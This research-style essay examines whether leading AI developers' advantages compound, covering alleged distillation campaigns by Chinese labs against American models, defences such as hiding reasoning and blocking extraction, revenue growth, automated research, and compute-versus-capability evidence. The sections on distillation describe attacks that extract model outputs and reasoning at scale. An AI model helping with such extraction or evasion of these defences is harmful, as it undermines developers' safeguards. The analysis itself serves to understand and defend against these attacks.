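Nobody outside the American companies has checked the counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, an American think tank that supports stronger defences, treats the February and June totals as allegations.

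The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much training data a rival obtained. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, suggested an average of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. Epoch AI used that figure to estimate that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens. The security agencies wrote of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests a lower average. But even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected 13 billion tokens, about three times as many as in the R1 dataset.

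### How much progress comes from copying?

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. A researcher at the American AI company Zyphra strongly disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that developers mostly use copied answers to give a model a first grasp of reasoning. The large gains, the researcher argues, come afterwards from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

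Copied answers make it cheaper to get started, but a developer can do without them. DeepSeek showed this when it trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, though the process was less efficient and the result "slightly wonky". The researcher thinks the real bottlenecks are varied tasks, accurate verifiers and good engineering, which each developer must build itself. American developers also pay human experts to write out their reasoning. Chinese developers could do the same if they lost access to American models. They copy from models instead because it is much cheaper, and so does Zyphra.

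The argument is persuasive about finished answers but less so about tasks and verifiers. If Anthropic's account is right, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, so a rival can use the leader's model to ease the shortages the researcher considers most important.

In February, Interconnects AI's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* identified the size of the benefit as the core question. Lambert (2026) discussed that question with Denain of Epoch AI in September, in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Lambert's earlier comments, as Epoch AI describes them, fall between the two extremes. He thought the amount of data MiniMax may have collected could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but he pointed out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

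Epoch AI tried to measure the benefit as a saving in compute. On GPQA, distilling R1 gave the Qwen students scores that would otherwise have required several times as much pre-training. On MATH the saving was at least a hundredfold. The difference suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to the overall benefit, so Epoch AI also looked for cases in which a model kept its abilities across many tests:

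- Olmo 3, an open model from the American research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

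Epoch AI tentatively concluded from this patchy evidence that distillation could cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation let those two companies do the same work with a quarter of the compute, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold.

None of this evidence compares a developer's progress with and without copying. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, comes closest. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. But ByteDance is much larger than MiniMax or Moonshot, so its results are weak evidence of how they would do without Claude. Benchmark scores can't settle the question either, because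 they don't distinguish copied abilities from those a developer built itself.

Slowing the leaders down would show more clearly how much their rivals depend on them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese models' abilities into those developed at home and those derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. If the leader slowed down, a follower that depends mainly on distillation would slow down too, while one with strong research of its own could keep going and overtake.

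Copying also helps weaker rivals more. Training on Claude's outputs can improve a small developer's model a great deal, but it can improve an OpenAI model that is about as good as Claude much less. So distillation narrows the gap between the leading developers and everyone else more than the gap between first and second place. In the earlier model of the capability gap, the share of the benefit that a follower recovers by copying (*s*) would be higher for smaller developers.

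### Open teachers, datasets and methods

A rival can also learn from models whose developers have published the weights. Once it has downloaded such a model, no company can cut off its access, and it can read the model's reasoning in full and generate as much data as its own chips allow. It can also train its own model on the probabilities the downloaded model assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen tokens alone.

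Many of these teacher models are recent and capable. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss from August 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 from July and August 2026. Kulikov and colleagues used only open models to make their *Autodata* training examples.

Open models can also pass on abilities that their developers copied from closed ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a chain in which Chinese developers allegedly extract data from American models and publish the weights of their own models, which Western companies then lawfully use to train theirs. If this is right, a leader that lets one developer copy its model may end up helping many others.

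Published datasets are even cheaper because someone else has already paid to generate them. Ai2, Hugging Face and the Marin project release their models' training data, and Nvidia releases much of the data for its Nemotron models. These datasets are most useful for pre-training and early post-training, because reinforcement learning needs new attempts by the developer's own model.

Developers also publish their methods. Interconnects AI has compared the training recipes for several recent models. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning, trained one model on records of their reasoning, and then trained that model further with reinforcement learning. Zhipu trained GLM-5 on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general tasks. A rival that follows a published recipe still has to pay for the training, but it can skip many of the experiments that led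 to the recipe.

Rivals can sometimes come close to matching a system with only a little information about how it works. A small academic team got close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, before DeepMind had published the details. Their system scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and may have used less compute. Several developers built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. However, Epoch AI points out that ideas also spread to the leaders. They read the published research too, and they have more chips to put it to use.

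OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024, so a rival that could skip everything else would need only about a tenth as much money. If copying ideas saved a great deal, followers would spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs and less on experiments. Denain and Wu found that only MiniMax fits this pattern, and only if its video models are counted. They considered three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion. Z.ai's figures also end in June 2025, a year before the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Z.ai, so they don't include any savings from that campaign.

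### What can the leaders do about it?

Leading developers' most common defence is to hide their models' reasoning and show customers only the answer or a summary. Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects AI.

Anthropic measured how much the full reasoning helps by training student models on records from Claude Opus 4.8 and testing them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The journalist 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that students scored 80.4% when they learned from the full reasoning and 71.8% when they learned from summaries. Hiding the reasoning lowered the score by 8.6 percentage points, but models trained on the summaries could still program well.

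In tests on coding and defensive security, OpenAI also found that student models learn more from a model's exact reasoning than from summaries of it. OpenAI has made that exact reasoning much harder to extract. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's testers extracted protected reasoning in 54% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, which raises the average number of attempts per success from about 2 to 500.

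Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that a combination of measures has reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The company limits access to its models' reasoning, blocks attempts to extract it and closes accounts, some of them within two hours of an attack. These results don't measure how much worse the distillers' models became. If a rival would otherwise have collected 100 billion tokens, a 90% cut would leave 10 billion, still more than twice the size of the R1 dataset. A 99% cut would leave 1 billion.

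Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the student model is trained further with reinforcement learning. The 8.6-point difference in Anthropic's test could therefore overstate how well hiding the reasoning protects Anthropic from a rival that does its own reinforcement learning.

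Hiding reasoning disadvantages honest customers. O'Shei argues that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears there. Anthropic's blocking system also stops some legitimate requests, though fewer than one in a thousand.

Refusing to serve a whole country has not worked well by itself. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, yet it attributes hundreds of millions of exchanges with it to Chinese developers. A rival can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct copying. If only one company defends its models well, distillers can switch to another company's.

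Access controls also cost money. Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. A developer that needs cash to buy chips has an incentive to keep such customers.

Contracts seem to be a weaker defence. Anthropic says the campaigns it reported in February broke its terms of service, so the terms did not prevent them. Variant's *License to Distill*, a legal analysis from an investment firm, considers claims for copyright infringement, breach of contract and other civil wrongs. A copyright claim is doubtful because copyright protects works by human authors. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so it is hard to enforce against someone who bought the answers from another customer.

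Delaying release is the surest protection, since a rival can't query a model that nobody outside the company can use. Selling to selected customers first protects less. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos class, and it was a distillation case.

Delaying a model's release is also expensive. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would have brought in an extra fifth of that, holding it back for a quarter would cost $3.4 billion, about a third of what the company spent on compute that quarter. The chips that would have served customers could be used for research in the meantime, so the net loss would be smaller. But customers might move to a competitor that released its model sooner, and some might not come back.

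## Do revenue and automated research widen the lead as well?

Revenue and automated research, like synthetic data, can add to a developer's lead. A better model earns more money, which pays for more compute to train a still better one. A developer's models also do part of the work of building their successors. A developer that delays a release gives up revenue, but it can use the model in its own research before anyone else.

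### Growth in revenue

According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are growing at least about as fast as any company of their size ever has. The table shows annualised revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. OpenAI's first two figures are the combined total minus Anthropic's.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
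| Start of 2025 | about $5.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | about $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |

When a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its own share as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full price, so the table overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

Revenue growth may be slowing. The combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. You and Bye think coding agents may have given revenue a temporary boost, as ChatGPT did in 2023. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold with ChatGPT and GPT-4, then threefold the following year. Growth could surge again if later models can take on new kinds of work.

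The revenue loop strongly favours OpenAI and Anthropic over smaller developers. Every other company that mainly develops models was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. But the loop has not kept OpenAI's revenue ahead of Anthropic's. OpenAI earned more than five times as much as Anthropic at the start of 2025 and had more compute throughout, yet Anthropic reported more revenue by August 2026.

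### What happens when compute earns less

Dina reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. A fall like that can greatly slow the growth of a developer that pays for compute out of its own revenue.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on compute in a quarter and $6 billion on everything else. If each dollar of compute brings in $2, it earns $20 billion and has $4 billion left, enough to increase its compute spending by 40%. If each dollar brings in $1.72, it has $1.2 billion left, enough for a 12% increase. At $1.60, it has nothing left for an increase.

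Outside investors are covering the difference for now, so Anthropic has kept buying chips despite the lower ratio. But between the second and third quarters, its compute bill rose by $4.3 billion and its revenue rose by only $5.4 billion, or about $1.26 in added revenue for each extra dollar spent on compute.

The effect of the fall on the loop depends on its cause. High chip prices weaken the loop, but Anthropic plans to replace its expensive short-term contracts with cheaper long-term capacity, and TechCrunch, whose reporting Dina cites, thought the dip in margins was probably temporary. Research spending may strengthen the loop later, though it also lowers the ratio, because research compute earns nothing until customers pay for the resulting model.

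Anthropic's ratio is still much higher than the AI 2027 forecast assumed. Dean projected that the leading company would earn $45 billion in 2026 and spend $40 billion on compute, a ratio of about 1.1, rising to 1.4 in 2027. OpenAI is closer to that forecast. Its revenue was running at a little over $40 billion a year in August, and its compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion. OpenAI therefore relies more than Anthropic on investors' money to pay for compute, although the difference is exaggerated because OpenAI counts revenue more strictly.

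### How much research do the models do?

OpenAI has published two sets of internal measurements, both titled *Research acceleration* (September 2026 and November 2026). In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main November figures.

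| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily AI use, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

Better models may explain only part of the rise in success rates, because researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents. Mink notes in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that the spending figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, not what the computing costs OpenAI. Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that usage has recently doubled about once a month. That pace can't continue for long, because usage would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

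Agents are much better at some parts of research than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. High-level planning accounted for very little of what agents wrote in the months to August. Researchers also criticised the agents' judgement about what is worth trying.

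That last weakness may not persist. OpenAI's staff said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

### Is research getting faster?

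Agents can work many hours without making research much faster. To look for an effect on results, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

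In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

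Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of model capabilities to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A new training method can thus speed up progress about as much as METR measured in 2026. METR's case for the research loop depends on internal evidence about what caused the speed-up it measured, most of which outsiders can't check.

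### Using the model before anyone else

Even if AI speeds up research everywhere, a developer gains on its rivals only if its own models help it more than rivals' models help them. This could happen when a developer can use a new model before its rivals can. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a September post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, in which he called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn’t generally available". He wrote that large productivity gains had let OpenAI move some plans up by six months, and that it would ship the results at its developer conference instead of in mid-2027.

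This is one manager's account of some of the company's plans, and no measurement supports it. Shipping products six months early also doesn't mean the next model will arrive six months early.

Rivals can buy access to the model once it is on sale (Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude), but by then the developer may already be using its successor. On 8 September, soon after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a mathematical proof by a model it called significantly more capable than Astra. Liberty asks whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads to rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models, so the answer for the gap between them depends partly on how those models compare.

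Early access can also make a developer's chips more productive. OpenAI used Astra to help program its new Jalapeño chip. For selected parts of a model, the AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. A speedup like that across a whole fleet would be equivalent to having 50% to 80% more chips.

### Why experiments still need compute

Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works without using it to train models. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for coding and four for running experiments. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast. The team could run several projects at once, but then it would need more chips.

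The tenfold figure is only illustrative. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests estimating how much AI speeds up researchers' own work by surveying employees who understand exactly what each measure of speed-up means.

OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. Its researchers could already have used more chips than they had. In August, new security rules cut the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59% in a week. Researchers used most of the freed chips for other models, and total use hardly changed.

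Some useful research needs very little compute, though. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. A quarter took a negligible number of operations to develop, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

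The compute used in the other experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which is still well within a smaller developer's reach. But Barnett counted only published experiments. Failed attempts and full-scale tests can take far more compute, and the leaders' best methods may never be published.

### What an elasticity of one half means

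Economists describe how strongly research responds to compute with an elasticity. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the model is:

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)<sup>*ε*</sup>

Research productivity rises as AI models get better at helping with it. Gan sets *ε*, the elasticity of research pace to research compute, at one half, so the pace grows with the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute makes research ten times as fast.

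Gan applies this formula to the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that puts half its compute into research gets through the period in 18 months, while one that puts in a quarter takes 22.1 months. The same formula gives the delay for a rival that starts level with the leader but has less research compute.

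| Leader's research compute relative to the rival's | Leader's pace at equal capability | Rival finishes later by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.2× | 2.3 months |
| 2× | 1.4× | 4.1 months |
| 4× | 2× | 8.6 months |
| 10× | 3.2× | 15 months |

The delays are moderate because Gan assumes that every developer's compute doubles every six months. A rival with half the leader's compute will have as much in six months as the leader has now, so it can't end up more than six months behind. The ratio of 1.5 is close to OpenAI's estimated advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025, while smaller developers face ratios of ten or more. The delays in the table are for a rival that copies nothing.

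The elasticity of one half is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a leading developer. If it were 1, a twofold advantage in compute would double the pace. If it were a quarter, the leader would be only about 19% faster. Barnett's finding that many innovations needed little hardware is a reason to suspect a low value.

### AI 2027's steeper path

Dean assumes AI will speed up research far more in 2027 than anyone has measured so far. The table lists those assumptions alongside the forecast's compute for experiments, and the last column shows how much the extra compute alone would speed up research if the elasticity were one half.

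| Quarter of 2027 | Assumed speed-up from AI | Compute for experiments (H100e) | Pace from compute alone (first quarter = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4× | about 1 million | 1.0 |
| Second | 10× | 1.9 million | 1.4 |
| Third | 50× | 3.4 million | 1.9 |
| Fourth | 2,000× | 5.3 million | 2.3 |

The assumed speed-up grows 500-fold during the year, but the extra chips would only slightly more than double the pace. A 500-fold increase from chips alone would require 250,000 times as many. Nearly all the acceleration therefore comes from assuming that AI becomes a much better researcher and reaches superintelligence by the fourth quarter.

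Even with researchers that capable, Dean expects experiments to become the bottleneck. In the forecast, only 6% of compute goes to running AI researchers, because a larger share would leave them too few chips for experiments.

METR's estimate of 1.9 for October 2026 doesn't rule out a fourfold speed-up early in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers it several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. METR's estimate is only loosely comparable to Dean's figures, since METR measured benchmark scores and Dean's figures describe research progress as a whole. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that isn't evidence for a 2,000-fold speed-up.

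### Comparing the three loops

| Loop | Time for one turn | How easily rivals copy the gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | One model generation | Easily for finished answers, less so for tasks and verifiers | Strong that the data improves models, weak that it widens a lead |
| Revenue | Months for rented chips, years for new data centres | They can't copy it, but they can win customers or raise money | Strong that revenue is paying for compute |
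| Automated research | Days to months | They can buy released models, but not unreleased ones | Moderate for faster progress at one company, weak that it widens a lead |

The evidence is strongest for the revenue loop, which appears in company accounts, and this loop also does the most to widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic and smaller developers. Research agents widen it further. At list prices, giving 100 researchers as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher used in October would cost about $60 million a year, roughly a third of what MiniMax was spending annually on research compute in 2025.

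Automated research has more potential to grow quickly, since each better model can start helping as soon as it works. It is also the loop that outsiders can observe least. They would need comparable measurements from at least two leading developers to tell whether it widens the gap between first and second place. OpenAI measures how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them, while Anthropic estimates the share of its research that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Because these are different measures, comparing them can't show which company is gaining more.

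## Has more compute decided which developer leads?

A compute lead can keep a developer in first place only if compute determines which developer has the best model. So far, compute seems to have determined which companies can compete near the top, but not which of them leads.

### Evidence from 809 models

The main statistical evidence for compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Then they fitted this equation:

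log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

In this equation, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The period effect stands for methods that spread to all developers. The developer effect is whatever one company does better than others with the same compute, and the model effect is the part of the score the other terms don't explain.

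Each effect converts into an equivalent amount of compute. The period effect between the first year and the last nine months of the sample is 0.69. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.88, so shared progress was equivalent to using about 10<sup>0.88</sup>, or roughly 7.5, times as much compute.

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The score rose from 30% to 85%.

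| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to it.

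The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high. It relies on a third party's rough estimate that GPT-4.5 took 10<sup>27.6</sup> FLOP to train, about four times Epoch AI's highest estimate for any model, including those released in 2026. It also starts from Llama 2 70B, which wasn't the best model of 2023. SemiAnalysis describes Llama 2 70B as the first open model that approached the frontier. GPT-4 was already on sale, and analysts commonly put its training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's highest estimate is only 47 times that. At 0.79 points of log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, a 47-fold increase is worth 1.3 points, about twice as much as shared methods rather than four times.

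Compute remains the largest factor after these corrections, and it was also the largest when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the third party's estimates. But they excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. The result therefore mostly leaves out the period in which reinforcement learning became a major part of training. When they added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on training compute.

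The estimated effect of compute is also weaker among the larger models of the ten major developers, where ten times the compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. By the same conversion, shared progress was worth about a 50-fold increase in compute. That figure is very rough, because the regression has only 61 models and errors in the compute estimates would make compute look less important than it is.

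### How much is a lead worth?

If the leading developers have all increased their compute together, compute can explain most of the improvement since 2023 without explaining which developer is ahead in a given month. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores and the developer for 14%, while nearly half is specific to individual models.

The equation gives a rough idea of what a compute lead is worth. Suppose a follower's model scores 80%.

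| Leader's advantage in training compute | Leader's expected score |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 82% |
| 2× | 84% |
| 10× | 90% |
| 41× | 93% |

The ratio of 1.5 is close to OpenAI's overall compute advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025. The 41-fold advantage in the last row is the efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, after allowing for developer and release period. A 1.5-fold lead adds about two points, and ordinary variation between models can add or remove far more, but a tenfold lead is much harder to offset.

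Developers can also differ widely in how efficiently they use training compute. Small developers needed 60 times as much as Microsoft to get the same results, and Nvidia was about as efficient as Microsoft. DeepSeek's advantage over small developers was only 2.3-fold. Mertens and colleagues found these differences mostly in small, efficient models, and they think a company's own methods do more to reduce the compute such models need than to advance the frontier.

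The efficiency estimates for the leading developers are too imprecise to rank them. They put OpenAI at about 10 times the efficiency of small developers and Anthropic at about 9 times. But the standard errors are so large that OpenAI's true figure could be anywhere from a fifth of small developers' efficiency to more than 500 times it.

The study also attributes gains from synthetic data to method rather than compute. It calculates compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which covers training the student but not generating its data. A company that uses a lot of compute on a teacher model and then trains a small student on the output will look very efficient. Some of the "secret sauce" may therefore be uncounted compute.

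### Training runs in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, the highest of the Epoch AI estimates charted by Our World in Data. The seven largest estimated runs were all by OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. But about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models.

Anthropic has since given an upper limit on the training compute of most of its 2026 models. Its chief science officer discussed the company's training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article of 4 December. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the main figure, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Many took "considerably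 less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

Astra's run was therefore more than nine times as large as most of Anthropic's, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. But the models that matter for this comparison may be exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with larger runs for its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. Nesov considers it possible that the original Fable 5 used about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would make Astra's run only about three times as large.

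A small final training run can also depend on a larger one. Nesov suspects that Anthropic improved one of its Opus models partly by distilling the larger Mythos. In that case, the Opus run might be under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but a developer without a model like Mythos could not reproduce the result with the same compute.

Anthropic has kept its runs fairly small before. In early 2025 it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a statement reposted by Willison (2025). Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140 on Anthropic's own capability index and GPT-4.5 scores 137. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores 149, although its loss after pre-training was worse than GPT-4.5's. The three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 had almost the same loss, but their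 scores rose from 130 to 140. Anthropic tested the models in different configurations, so small differences don't mean much.

OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published in November, its chief scientist, Pachocki, gave the pre-training loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, but the loss of its base models hardly improved, so the gains of those years came mostly from reinforcement learning and other post-training.

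Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of the models' capabilities haven't accelerated nearly as much. Part of the pattern may come from how loss was measured, because OpenAI tested the models on a small set of its own code and changed how they split text into tokens after GPT-4. Still, neither compute nor loss has tracked capability closely from one model to the next.

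### Magic's cheaper pre-training

A small developer could make up for a shortage of chips with better methods, and Magic, which builds coding models, says it has done so. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, for roughly $0.5 million. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and got a lower loss than any open base model it tested.

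Magic tested the models on text they had not trained on, including private code, recent research papers and worked mathematics problems. Another company, Fireworks, checked the scores of the open models. The advantage depends heavily on the material. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is 21-fold on mathematics papers, 48-fold on code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning.

The comparison with the leaders is much weaker because Magic couldn't test the base models behind Claude, Gemini or GPT. It cites a 3.3-fold efficiency gain for Meta's Muse Spark over Moonshot's Kimi K2. Magic's advantage over Kimi K2 on code is 31-fold, so its advantage over Muse Spark might be about ninefold. OpenAI and Anthropic may have found many of the same improvements and kept them private.

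Magic also has a commercial interest in the result. It chose the tests, some of which use its own code, and favoured programming and AI research over subjects such as local news when selecting training data. A low loss doesn't show that the finished model would be a good agent after reinforcement learning. The largest run used only about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Astra, so the advantage may shrink at larger scales.

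If the advantage holds at that scale, it would temporarily cancel a tenfold shortage of chips. Chips would still matter, because a leader that discovered the same methods could apply them to a much larger training run.

### Chinese developers as a natural experiment

Chinese developers are a test of how companies with strong researchers do with far less compute. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about 1 million H100e, while OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million. Epoch AI adds that the Chinese share had fallen over time. Smuggling probably doesn't close the gap. One estimate is that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024, but matching an American hyperscaler would take millions.

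If compute alone decided which developer leads, Chinese models should be far behind. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is equivalent to about 3.5-fold a year. Together they raise effective compute about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that had a tenth of the leader's training compute and used it equally well would be about ten months behind.

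The measured delay is mostly shorter. The best Chinese models have published weights, so analysts usually compare open-weight models with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched each open model with the first publicly sold closed model that had scored at least as well on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368.

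Other measures give a wider range. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with private questions. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) uses 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | Delay of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
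| Average of 18 benchmarks, June 2026 (Dborin) | just under 5 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The delay is longer on private benchmarks, so the other figures may understate it. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not, and a model trained on answers from a leader's model may do better on familiar questions than on new ones. On private tests, the delay is close to the ten months expected for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute.

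Most measures don't show the gap widening. The delays Raschka found at release have no clear trend:

| Open model | Delay when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
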